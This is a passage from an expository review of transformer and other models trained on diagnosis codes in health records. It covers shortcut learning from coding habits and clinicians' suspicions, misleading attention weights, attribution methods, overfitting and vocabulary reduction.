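Doctors record symptoms and tentative diagnoses while they are still looking for the cause. Gao and colleagues describe a 66-year-old in the EHRSHOT records who had a blocked bile duct, a bile duct infection and abdominal pain, and who was diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within the following year. A pancreatic tumour can cause all three, so a model that predicts a higher risk from these codes is using a real medical relation. But the same codes show that doctors are already investigating the right part of the body, so a model with a high AUROC just before the diagnosis may add little to what they already suspect.

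Predicting further ahead reduces this effect. Delphi-2M's average AUROC fell from 0.76 for the next event to 0.70 when at least ten years separated prediction and diagnosis. Shmatko and colleagues say that next-event predictions often follow from acute illness or from doctors refining a diagnosis over weeks or months. Some decline would be natural anyway, since distant events are harder to predict. Much of the model's ability remains after ten years, and a work-up already under way at the time of prediction cannot explain it.

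The evidence is mixed on the shortcut people suspect first, the number of visits and codes. In Gao and colleagues' count model, frequent contact with health care was among the strongest predictors of a long hospital stay. In the English records, by contrast, counting how often each disease appeared worked worse than noting whether it appeared, and better only than using no disease information. Beaney and colleagues conclude that raw code frequency does not directly reflect how severe a disease is. Code frequency depends partly on the practice and on whether the disease counts towards a quality measure for practices. Earlier work they cite found more repeated codes among some ethnic groups and in poorer areas.

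The transformers in that study did well even though they also read repeated codes. Beaney and colleagues suggest that attention lets a model regulate the influence of repeats. They may be right, but they did not test this, and a model that regulates repeats could be using either clinical meaning or a shortcut. It might learn the clinical fact that a fifth diabetes code adds nothing to the first, or it might use repeated codes as a sign that the practice tends to serve a certain kind of patient.

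The clearest evidence of an actual transformer learning a shortcut comes from differences between data sources. UK Biobank combines self-reports, general-practice records, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registers, but not every source covers every participant. If a person's hospital data are missing, so are all the diseases that only hospitals record. Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases found exclusively in hospital records, Shmatko and colleagues found that it predicted rates ten times higher, on average, for people whose history already contained hospital data. Similarly, hospitals supply 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and Delphi-2M predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital data as for people with none.

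Part of this surely has medical causes, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, and a hospital stay can itself lead to an infection. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some associations may reflect true disease pathways but judge that others are artefacts of incomplete data. A tenfold difference that follows the boundaries between data sources is hard to explain by illness alone. But the model's average AUROC was only slightly lower in Danish registers than in later UK Biobank data (0.67 versus 0.69), so source effects cannot explain most of its performance.

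Coding can also differ within one hospital. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* notes that emergency patients may receive a code only for the complaint that brought them in, while inpatients may also receive codes for unrelated chronic diseases. A model can therefore use the length and variety of a code list to infer whether someone was an emergency patient or an inpatient.

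### Clinical judgement as a predictor

In many of these patterns, the model relies on a clinician's opinion that is already in the record. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from leakage in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. Using a discharge code for a prediction made at admission is leakage, because the code was not yet available. A blood test that a doctor ordered an hour before the prediction because she suspected sepsis is legitimate input. But if the model's alarm depends on that order, the model cannot be expected to raise it before she suspects sepsis. Checking timestamps will catch the discharge code but not this dependence on the doctor's suspicion.

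*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) found that models using only administrative data and care-team activity approached the performance of models with full health records. The study covered 42,896,026 stays of more than one day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Its neural network received demographic details, information about the provider, and the list of charges from the first day. For a patient with a heart attack, the charges might include an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests and an aspirin tablet. They record that someone ordered the troponin tests, but not the results.

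The table compares the network with published models that had the full record, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call this a modest shortfall. For deaths it is larger than it looks, since an AUROC of 0.89 means that the model puts 11% of pairs in the wrong order, against 5% for the full record. The comparison is also indirect, because the full-record models came from 216,221 patients at two hospitals, while the charges network used data from 973 hospitals, with a "first day" that sometimes began shortly before midnight. The study shows that a record of clinicians' actions, without any measurements, is enough for a good score, but not that the full-record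 models relied on those actions.

The study's inputs were charges, not diagnosis codes, but its argument also applies to codes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues classify diagnoses, test orders and prescriptions as data that clinicians initiate. By that classification, every code in BEHRT's input is a clinician's conclusion. Such a model does receive information from measurements indirectly, because a doctor who records I21 has normally seen the troponin result. But it has no independent measurement that could show the doctor was wrong.

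Two models for the same task can differ greatly in how much they depend on clinicians' suspicions, and the difference would not be visible in their overall scores. Yang, Jiao and colleagues cite an evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It dropped to 0.47, no better than guessing, when the evaluators removed predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. An updated version's AUROC hardly changed under a similar test, going from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. The two tests used different cut-off events, and cutting off the data also changes which patients remain, so the drop does not measure exactly how much the clinicians contributed. Neither version is a transformer trained on diagnosis codes.

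### When a serious disease looks protective

Recording habits can even make a condition that raises the risk of death appear to lower it. Suppose diabetes raises the risk of death in both critically ill and stable patients at a hospital. Coders fill the lists of critically ill patients with acute problems and rarely record diabetes, but they have room to include it for stable patients. A classifier could then learn to associate the diabetes code with survival, because the code appears more often in the records of stable patients.

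| Patients | Number | Deaths | Number with diabetes coded | Deaths among those coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill, diabetes | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Critically ill, no diabetes | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable, diabetes | 200 | 10 | 180 | 9 |
| Stable, no diabetes | 600 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 300 patients who have diabetes, 60 die (20%), compared with 52 of the 700 who don't have it (7%). But only 14 of the 190 patients with the diabetes code die (7%), compared with 98 of the 810 without the code (12%). A model given only this code will predict a lower risk of death when the code is present, and that prediction will be accurate on these data.

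More context can correct the error. If other codes show which patients are critically ill, a model can compare patients with and without the diabetes code within each group. Among the critically ill, 50% of those with the code die, compared with 45% of those without it. Among stable patients, the figures are 5% and 2%. The code is now associated with higher mortality in both groups, which is medically correct. In this way, a model that considers codes together could come closer to clinical meaning than one that considers each code separately, provided the other codes describe the severity of illness well enough.

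Lin, Kuukka and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying health conditions in older adults in textual health records*, studied 102,525 patients in Finland who were between 50 and 80 at the start. They identified incontinence in two ways, from ICD-10 codes and with a language model that searched the free-text notes. Patients whose notes mentioned incontinence died at about twice the rate of other patients of the same age and sex (hazard ratio 1.99). For patients with an incontinence code, the hazard ratio was 0.65, which would suggest that incontinence protected them.

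The survival rate that Lin and colleagues use to explain the reversal doesn't explain much, because 78% of the coded patients were alive at the end of the study, as were 79% of all patients. A more promising clue is that the two methods found largely different people. Only 1,200 of the 3,873 patients with a code were also found by the search of the notes, and women made up 79% of the coded group but 57% of the group from the notes. Although Lin and colleagues did not test this, doctors may code incontinence when a fairly healthy person seeks treatment for it, while in a frail patient with many problems, a nurse mentions it in the notes.

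Some codes look protective because a patient has to survive long enough to receive them. I25.2, an old heart attack, applies only to people who have lived through the dangerous first weeks. Other codes suggest that nothing worse was going on. A superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code in Ramadan and colleagues' XGBoost model for deaths in hospital. They suspect that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is stable. For one patient in Fang and colleagues' study, a code for a routine check-up without abnormal findings lowered the predicted risk of kidney disease by more than any single abnormal test result raised it. The check-up code is some evidence of health, since a doctor looked and found nothing, but the same patient's record contained four sets of blood tests with signs of failing kidneys.

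### If the signals will still be there

A classifier that hasn't learned clinical meaning may still be useful if the hospital keeps working in the same way. Doctors' suspicions are often well founded, and a model can combine those of a whole ward into one ranking of patients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues say that such predictions remain valuable. Yang, Jiao and colleagues also accept using signals from the care process to rank patients in the setting where the model was tested.

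The reply is sound where its condition holds, but that condition is harder to meet with diagnosis codes than it seems. Codes for the current admission usually do not exist during the patient's stay, so a hospital cannot use them then, however stable its habits are. Codes from earlier visits are available, but a model that needs test results is of little help to a patient nobody has thought to test. Yang, Jiao and colleagues note that patients may go untested most often where staff and equipment are scarce.

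The model can also change the habits it depends on. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition. The test comes back normal and she rules the condition out, but the model still reports a high risk because she ordered the test. If she investigates further because of the warning, her behaviour no longer matches the records the model was trained on.

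## Why does attention gather on frequent codes, and what does that show?

Researchers often look first at attention weights to find out which signals a transformer relies on, because the model already computes them and each weight belongs to a particular token. Added up over many patients, the weights can concentrate on a few common codes, such as I10 (high blood pressure). This skew has several possible causes, and some of them would produce it even in a model that had learned a great deal of medicine, so skew alone doesn't show that a model relies on common codes instead of clinical meaning.

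### Common codes fill the records and the training

A small number of codes makes up most of a model's input. The training set in *EHRAdapt* (2026) has 717 million clinical events of 78,384 types, more than half of which are diagnoses. Half the types occur about 20 times or fewer, while the most common one occurs 87.6 million times and makes up 12% of all events. The published decile boundaries imply that the most frequent tenth of types accounts for at least 97% of events.

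The frequencies of diagnosis codes on their own are also very uneven. *Construction of a semi-automatic ICD-10 coding system* reports 2,380,623 diagnosis codes for 383,440 discharged patients. Three of the 8,074 distinct codes, for coronary heart disease, hypertension and type 2 diabetes, make up 7.6% of the total. *Age density patterns in patients medical conditions* reports that about half of the ICD-10 codes in 47 million diagnoses from Brazilian insurance claims occur fewer than 100 times. In *The languages of health in general practice electronic patient records*, Kalankesh, New and colleagues (2014) found that diagnoses and procedures in Salford's general practices follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common code appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. The statistics of the diagnosis codes also differed between practices, so local habits or patients probably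 affect them.

These frequencies skew attention even in a model that weights all tokens equally. Suppose a history has ten tokens, one of which is I10. I10 gets 10% of the attention. If the clinic's software then copies I10 into four more visits, five of the 14 tokens are I10, and its share rises to 36%, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. The larger share can still change the predicted risk, because I10's value vector now makes up more of the average that the attention layer passes on.

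Frequent codes also get more training. A type that occurs 20 times in 717 million events has at most 20 chances per pass through the data to move away from its random initial vector, while the model has far more examples from which to learn when to attend to a common code. Pretraining adds to the imbalance if it hides tokens at random. An event type that makes up 12% of the data then makes up about 12% of the hidden tokens, so common codes account for much of the error that training minimizes. *ChronoFormer* (2025) counteracts this by hiding rare codes more often.

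A model can learn to ignore a common token, so more training on a code need not lead to more attention. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) compared attention with word frequency in BERT, the language model whose design BEHRT adapts. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its average attention weight was 0.06, which is close to zero. This result may not apply to diagnosis codes, because the most frequent English words, such as "the" and "of", carry little content, whereas I10 gives important information about a patient.

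### Tokens that attract attention whatever they contain

Softmax makes the attention weights in each row add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even if nothing in the patient's history is relevant to the token being updated. Many transformers put most of it on one uninformative token, known as an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of this effect. In large language models the sink is usually the first token of the text, and in BERT it is often one of the markers that the software inserts at the start of the text and between passages. BEHRT has similar markers at the start of a patient's history and between visits.

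*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention models must develop a sink to solve some tasks, however they are trained. In one such task, the model must summarise the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears and output zero otherwise. The model can solve this task without a sink if softmax is replaced with a function whose weights don't have to add up to 1. A clinical counterpart would be an attention operation that gathers earlier heart diagnoses when it reaches a code for chest pain and outputs zero at other codes. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) adds that training a softmax model can itself push the weights towards a single token.

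A sink may contribute very little even when its attention weight is large. Each token contributes its attention weight multiplied by a transformed version of its vector, so the length (norm) of the transformed vector matters as much as the weight. Suppose a visit separator has a weight of 0.80 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while I21 (acute myocardial infarction) has a weight of 0.15 and a transformed vector of length 2. The separator then contributes a vector of length 0.08, and I21 contributes one of length 0.30, almost four times as long. A plot of the attention weights would still show a much larger value for the separator.

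Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT using 992 Wikipedia passages. For the separator marker, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. Vector length also had a correlation of 0.75 with word frequency rank, meaning that common words tended to have shorter vectors. These shorter vectors reduced the influence of the most common words in BERT, an effect that attention weights alone do not show.

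Some sinks do affect a model's output, however. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the vectors of sink tokens in a language model point away from those of meaningful tokens. Setting the first token's value vectors to zero made the model's predictions worse, which suggests that sinks help suppress noise.

An ordinary code could also become a sink. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports one explanation for BERT's heavy attention to full stops and commas: they are almost as frequent as the special markers, so the model may have learned to use them for the same purpose. I10 appears in so many histories that it might serve as a sink in a code model, in which case its high weight would have little to do with blood pressure. Su and colleagues stress that a sink must contribute little information as well as receive a high weight. Researchers could test the conjecture about I10 by checking whether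 it meets both conditions.

### Adding up over patients

The last cause of skew is how attention is summarized, not the model itself. Suppose code A appears once in the histories of 6,000 patients and gets an attention weight of 0.05 each time, while code B appears once in the histories of 100 patients and gets 0.40. Total attention is 300 for A and 40 for B, so A's bar in a chart of these totals would be 7.5 times as long, although B gets eight times as much attention per occurrence.

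Dividing by the number of occurrences fixes this, but it introduces another problem. In a history of four tokens, even uniform attention gives each one 0.25, whereas in a history of 40 tokens each gets 0.025. A fairer measure compares the attention a code received with what uniform attention would have given it:

R(c) = Σ a / Σ (1/n)

Both sums run over all occurrences of code c, where a is the attention weight of an occurrence and n is the number of tokens among which the model divided its attention. In GPT-style models, which only look backwards, n is the number of tokens up to that point in the history. A ratio of 1 means that the code got an even share of attention. The table shows the ratio for the two codes under two assumptions about B's patients.

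| Code | Occurrences | Tokens per history | Total attention | Total if uniform | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 20 | 300 | 300 | 1.0 |
| B, long histories | 100 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 8.0 |
| B, short histories | 100 | 4 | 40 | 25 | 1.6 |

Code A has the highest total attention, although the model does not attend to it preferentially. The model does attend preferentially to code B, but how strongly depends on the length of the histories in which B appears.

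A ratio above 1 may still come from frequency, for example because the model saw the code more often in training. It helps to compare the code with others that are about equally common. If I10 has a ratio of 1.5 and so do most codes of similar frequency, the excess probably has little to do with high blood pressure. If those codes have ratios close to 1, the excess comes from something specific to I10, which could be either its medical content or the way clinics use it.

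*Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (Redekop, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks codes by how often they receive high attention, without such a correction. Redekop and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on records drawn from a cohort of 2.4 million patients at a Los Angeles health system. "Zero-shot" means that the model forecasts diseases without being fine-tuned for them. Whenever its top forecast for a test patient was the disease of interest, they took the 15 tokens in the patient's history with the highest attention. They then listed the ten codes that appeared most often among these tokens across all patients, and scaled the counts so that the most frequent code scored 1.

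For heart failure, the list included atrial fibrillation, medication for high blood pressure and heart rate measurements. For major depression, it included obesity, allergic rhinitis and sleep apnoea. Most of these have a plausible medical link to the disease. They are also common in patients' records, and the method is more likely to list common entries. If the model chose 15 tokens at random from a full history of 512, a code that occurs once would be among them in 3% of patients, and a code that occurs 20 times in 45%. Redekop and colleagues had also removed codes found in less than 0.1% of the database, so the rarest codes could not appear.

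The list therefore does not distinguish codes that the model singles out from codes that are simply common. It would help to know how often allergic rhinitis is among the top 15 tokens when the model predicts something other than depression. Redekop and colleagues caution that the model may rely on correlated codes in a patient's history instead of causal understanding.

### Is attention an explanation at all?

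Even a corrected ranking only shows which codes get the most attention weight, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether these weights explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on texts such as film reviews and hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

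Neither expectation held up well. Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. For film reviews, the average agreement between the two rankings was 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words before the attention layer. Shuffling the attention weights among the words often made little difference to the prediction. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found some. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones "was", yet the network gave the review the same probability of being negative. Summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words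 in them revealed the answer, and moving attention off those words did change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network computes its attention weights with parameters trained with the rest of the model, so weights picked separately for each text do not show that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

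Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments gave each side some support. When they fixed the attention at uniform weights, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. Where a network doesn't need attention, its attention weights cannot explain much. They then passed the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. For diabetes, this network scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original network's weights, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks that made nearly the same predictions with clearly different attention. They concluded that attention can be a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to people, without being a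 faithful account of how the network reached its answer.

With diagnosis codes, an explanation that is only plausible can mislead. A chart with high attention on I21 looks reassuring to a cardiologist whether or not the model used I21 in a medically sensible way. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested attention-based explanations on people, using only tasks where attention agrees well with other importance measures. They still concluded that these explanations do not work for increasing trust and reliance.

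The 2019 experiments used recurrent networks on text, so their numbers don't apply to BEHRT, but transformers have the same problem to a greater degree. After BEHRT's first layer, the vector at I10's position contains information from other codes, so a high weight on that position in the sixth layer may have little to do with I10. The uniform-attention test would work unchanged on a code model. If the model scored equally well with every weight fixed at 1/n, a skew in its learned weights could not account for its score.

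*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* compares attention in an intensive care transformer with SHAP, a method that scores each input's effect on the output. The two agreed on heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. They differed on other inputs: attention was sometimes higher on vital signs that staff measured often, while SHAP gave relatively high importance to laboratory values. Some of the attention on frequent inputs therefore overstated their effect on the predicted risk in this model.

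### Integrated gradients

Attribution methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients take the whole network into account, including the value vectors and the output layer. Integrated gradients compares the patient's actual input x with a neutral baseline input x′. It moves from one to the other in a straight line and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

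F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In a code model, each xᵢ is one number in a token's embedding, so summing the results over the embedding gives one score per token. The scores for all tokens add up to the difference between the model's outputs for x and x′. Software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points on the line.

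The choice of baseline can greatly change each code's score. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the risk only if a patient has both E11 (type 2 diabetes) and I21. We can write this as F = 0.10uv, where u is 1 if E11 is present, v is 1 if I21 is present, and each is otherwise 0. With a baseline of neither code, u and v both equal α along the line. The derivative with respect to u is 0.10α, which averages 0.05, so E11 and I21 each get a score of 0.05. If the baseline is instead a patient who already has E11, then E11 gets 0 and I21 gets the full 0.10. Both results are correct for their baselines, but the even split in the first case hides that neither code has any effect alone.

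In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to their model BERT-LER, which reads diagnoses, medication, procedures and laboratory results. For most tokens, they used an embedding of zeros as the baseline. Age, sex and ethnicity always appear at the start of the input, so a zero baseline would not be neutral for them and would inflate their scores. They used the average embedding of each of these categories instead, and the middle of the range for laboratory results.

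They averaged each token's scores over the test patients, which avoids the summation problem, and then multiplied the average by

max(0, 1 − k/n)

where n is the number of times the token occurs and k is a minimum that the user sets. This lowers the rank of infrequent tokens, whose averages are unreliable. With k = 30, a token that occurs 40 times keeps 25% of its score, one that occurs 300 times keeps 90%, and one that occurs 3,000 times keeps 99%. If codes A and B had attribution scores of 0.05 and 0.40, B would still come out well ahead, at 0.28 against just under 0.05. The adjustment can hide an important rare code, but it gives very common codes almost no advantage over moderately common ones.

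One task was to predict which patients with well-controlled asthma would lose control of it in the following year. The top-ranked tokens included asthma diagnoses, quick-relief inhalers, steroid combinations and obesity. Du and colleagues point out that these match known risk factors and resemble the top features of XGBoost and of the recurrent network RETAIN. The agreement between models suggests that they learned the same patterns in the data, but not that the patterns are medical.

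The definition of the outcome gives a reason for doubt. Patients counted as having lost control of their asthma if, for example, the next year's record contained at least two outpatient visits with an asthma code or six prescriptions for quick-relief inhalers. A model could do fairly well by learning that people with asthma codes and inhaler prescriptions tend to get more of them. That pattern is partly due to the disease and partly due to how clinics code and prescribe. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease also ranked high, which is odd because the study was supposed to exclude patients who already had it.

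Du and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the attributions only against medical knowledge and did not formally test whether the scores reflect what the model does. They also note that integrated gradients can spread importance over correlated tokens. For instance, the same inhaler can appear under several drug codes, and each code gets only part of the importance. And a laboratory test may matter because a doctor ordered it, whatever its result.

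### When the summary counts tokens again

A method that doesn't use attention can run into the same frequency problem. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to explain CLMBR, the pretrained transformer from the EHRSHOT comparisons. They trained a much smaller transformer to imitate its predictions, then applied SHAP to the imitation. SHAP scores an input by how much the output changes, on average, when that input is added to different combinations of the others. They then calculated what share of the important tokens were on a list of clinically validated predictors. The share was 31% for long hospital stays and 27% for transfers to intensive care.

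These percentages depend on how often a token occurs, because the formula counts occurrences and ignores the size of the SHAP values. The most frequent tokens were also mostly on the validated list.

| | Long stay | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the SHAP analysis | 7,296 | 7,305 |
| On the validated list | 2,257 | 1,985 |
| From the five most frequent codes | 2,109 | 1,786 |

The five most frequent codes for long stays were heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. All but diastolic pressure are on the validated list, and those four supply 80% of the validated tokens. Hospital staff measure them in almost everyone, several times a day. A high percentage of validated tokens could therefore come from a model that had learned how vital signs predict a long stay, or from a random selection of tokens from the records. Interpreting the 31% result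 requires the share of validated tokens among all events in these records, which is missing. If that share were 10%, the result would be well above chance, but if it were 30%, the result would be about what random selection produces.

It is also uncertain how much the imitation reveals about CLMBR. For transfers to intensive care, the imitation had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.9938 on a test set of about 487 patients. These figures are consistent with CLMBR flagging four patients and the imitation flagging only one of them. Huang and colleagues list the mismatch between the two models as a limitation. They also found that measured values and time gaps contributed more than the codes, so their results are only indirect evidence about models that use only diagnoses.

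### When skew points to a shortcut

A skew in total attention toward frequent codes isn't evidence of a shortcut by itself, because a model that gave every code equal attention would show it too. Even if a frequent code gets much more attention than it would under that uniform model, that isn't enough evidence either. High blood pressure (code I10) helps cause heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, so a model that had learned these relations could also give I10 extra weight in many patients.

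The skew is evidence of a shortcut if it changes the prediction and follows the way codes are recorded rather than the patient's condition. Suppose two clinics treat equally ill patients, but the software at one of them copies I10 into every visit. If the copies draw attention to I10 and raise the predicted risks at that clinic, the model is using a shortcut. This can happen even if I10's ratio is 1, because the model may treat each copy like any other token while the number of copies still affects the prediction. If the predicted risks are the same at both clinics, the skew is harmless.

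Attention weights alone cannot show whether a classifier has learned clinical meaning or shortcuts. That requires an experiment that changes the input, such as deleting the codes with the most attention. A shift in attention after researchers merge codes into a smaller vocabulary is not enough evidence on its own, because merging also changes how frequent the tokens are.

A model with no visible skew may still rely on a shortcut, such as a code that one ward's staff add when they are worried. Even if that code decided the prediction for all 100 patients who have it, its total attention in a sum like the one above could not exceed 100. Code A reached 300 in that sum even though the model gave it no extra weight.

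## Is the problem overfitting, and does a smaller vocabulary cure it?

A model overfits when it fits accidents of its training patients. For example, it might rely on a rare code that happened to appear in three patients who all died, but that code probably will not predict death in new patients. If the model instead relies on a code that a ward's staff add when they are worried about a patient, it has learned a shortcut, and that code will still predict death among next month's patients on the ward.

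These failures show up in different tests. The table gives invented AUROCs for three models.

| Model | Training patients | New patients, same hospital | New patients, after recording habits change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfits | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Relies on a shortcut | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Responds to the patient's condition | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

An overfitted model scores worse on new patients from the same hospital, but a model that learned a shortcut scores the same there as one that learned clinical meaning. More training data reduces overfitting because chance patterns average out over more patients. But a shortcut is a real pattern at that hospital, so more patients from there only help the model learn it more precisely.

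A popular way to improve models trained on diagnosis codes is to merge or drop codes until the vocabulary is much smaller. The main argument for doing so is that it reduces overfitting.

### How rare codes invite overfitting

Suppose 20% of the training patients have the outcome, and an unrelated code appears in three patients' records. The chance that all three have the outcome is 0.2³ = 0.008. With 10,000 such codes, about 80 will look like perfect predictors by chance. Roughly 5,120 others will look perfectly protective, because 0.8³ = 0.512. New patients with any of these codes will have the outcome 20% of the time, like everyone else.

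A transformer has enough parameters to memorize such coincidences. If each code's embedding has 256 numbers and only three patients have a particular code, fine-tuning adjusts all 256 numbers using those three patients' outcomes.

Still, single rare codes can cause only limited overfitting. The 80 codes that look like perfect predictors involve at most 240 training patients, or 0.5% of a training set of 50,000. Combinations are probably the bigger problem, since attention lets a model respond to codes in pairs. A vocabulary of 32,662 codes allows 533 million pairs, and many pairs occur in only a few patients even when both codes are fairly common.

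Merging makes these accidents much less likely. If ten of the three-patient codes become one token, that token has 30 carriers, assuming nobody had two of the codes. The chance that at least half of them have the outcome is about 0.02%, so among 1,000 such tokens we would expect this to happen to fewer than one. This calculation holds even if the ten codes have nothing medical in common.

Real vocabularies contain many rare codes, especially at the finest levels of the ICD tree, as *SMI* (2026) shows for MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. *Predicting 30-day hospital readmissions using artificial neural networks with medical code embedding* plotted learned code vectors and found that frequent codes from the same disease category formed clusters, but infrequent ones formed a cloud without a clear pattern, likely because of their rarity.

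Small training sets add to the difficulty. *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment* (Pollington, Denaxas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 62 studies of patients' histories. In one, a recurrent network did worse than logistic regression and random forests when trained on fewer than about 25,000 examples, although this depended on the input.

Simple models can also perform worse when given more codes. When Yang and colleagues predicted self-harm among veterans, giving logistic regression the full history instead of the last five visits cut its AUPRC from 6.9% to 3.2%, while TransformEHR's rose from 13.8% to 16.7%. They relate the difference to how well each kind of model handles long histories. Overfitting is another possible explanation, because the full history contains everything in the short one, plus many more codes to fit to only 1,342 cases.

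### How researchers detect and limit it

Overfitting is usually visible in training curves, which track a model's errors on its training patients and on a separate validation group. Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *BiPETE*, a transformer that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders in people with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Its input is up to 15 months of diagnoses, medication, abnormal laboratory results and emergency visits from All of Us, a US research programme. Lee and colleagues did not pretrain it, so it learned only from predicting this one outcome.

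In the depression cohort of 65,643 people, BiPETE's accuracy on the training patients came close to 100%. Its validation loss, the average penalty for its predictions on the validation patients, began to rise after the 15th of 30 passes through the data. Lee and colleagues treat this as a sign of overfitting and address it with early stopping, which ends training when the validation loss stops improving.

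BiPETE's overfitting is unsurprising, because the model has 48 million parameters and the whole depression dataset has only 4.7 million tokens, or about ten parameters per token. Lee and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from language models that recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which would require roughly 200 times as much data as they had. That rule is about using computing power efficiently and does not set a threshold for overfitting, but the shortfall is very large.

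Validation loss can rise without the ranking of patients getting worse. If the model gives a patient without the outcome a risk of 60%, the loss for that patient is −ln(0.40) = 0.92. If further training raises the predicted risk to 99%, the loss is 4.6. But if the predicted risks of the true cases also rise, the order of the patients, and therefore AUROC, may stay the same. Overfitting can therefore damage calibration before it damages the ranking.

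A test on held-out data only detects overfitting if researchers split the data by patient. For example, a hospital might have only one patient with E75.2, a code for Fabry disease and some related inherited disorders. Suppose she has come in ten times and usually returned within a month. If the software splits visits at random, eight of hers may land in the training set and two in the test set. The model can then use E75.2 to recognise her, and memorising her history will raise its test score for predicting readmission.

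The rule has reasonable exceptions. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) included some test patients' earlier records in the pretraining data, but no events after a cut-off date. They argue that a hospital would also apply a model to patients it already knows. That is fair for a hospital that plans to do so, but the scores are then weaker evidence of how well the model would do with new patients.

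Other remedies work during training. Dropout sets a random share of the numbers inside the network to zero at each step, so the model cannot depend on any one of them. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero. Yang and colleagues used both for TransformEHR, with a dropout rate of 10%. To stop the model from memorising the data, they also removed a random 15% of the visits from each history during pretraining, so a history of ten visits rarely appeared in the same form twice.

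They also tested TransformEHR at 121 veterans' facilities that were absent from its pretraining data. Its AUPRC for self-harm did not differ significantly between these facilities and the others, so the model had probably not overfitted to particular facilities. But all of them belong to one health system, with the same kinds of coding staff and the same uses for the codes, so this test could not show whether the model relied on coding habits shared across the system.

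None of these methods targets shortcuts. If a ward's staff add a certain code at every visit when they are worried about a patient, a model with 15% of the visits removed from its input still sees that code in the other 85%.

### Ways to shrink a vocabulary

The crudest method is a frequency cut-off, which keeps only the most common codes and can remove a rare disease from a patient's history entirely. CLMBR, the pretrained transformer from the EHRSHOT comparisons, keeps the 65,536 most frequent codes in its pretraining data, according to Du and colleagues. That is how many values a 16-bit integer can represent, so the cut-off has no medical basis. More than half of the vocabulary (37,590 entries) represents laboratory tests, because each combination of a test and a range of results has its own token.

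Shortening ICD-10 codes to three characters keeps the general diagnosis but drops detail, so I21.0 (a heart attack through the front wall) and I21.9 (a heart attack with no further detail) both become I21. Lee and colleagues did this for BiPETE and cut the diagnosis vocabulary of the depression cohort by 95%, from 32,662 codes to 1,625. If each embedding had 256 numbers, for example, the diagnosis part of the embedding table would shrink from 8.4 million parameters to 0.4 million. The number of possible pairs of codes falls from 533 million to 1.3 million, which still leaves many opportunities to overfit.

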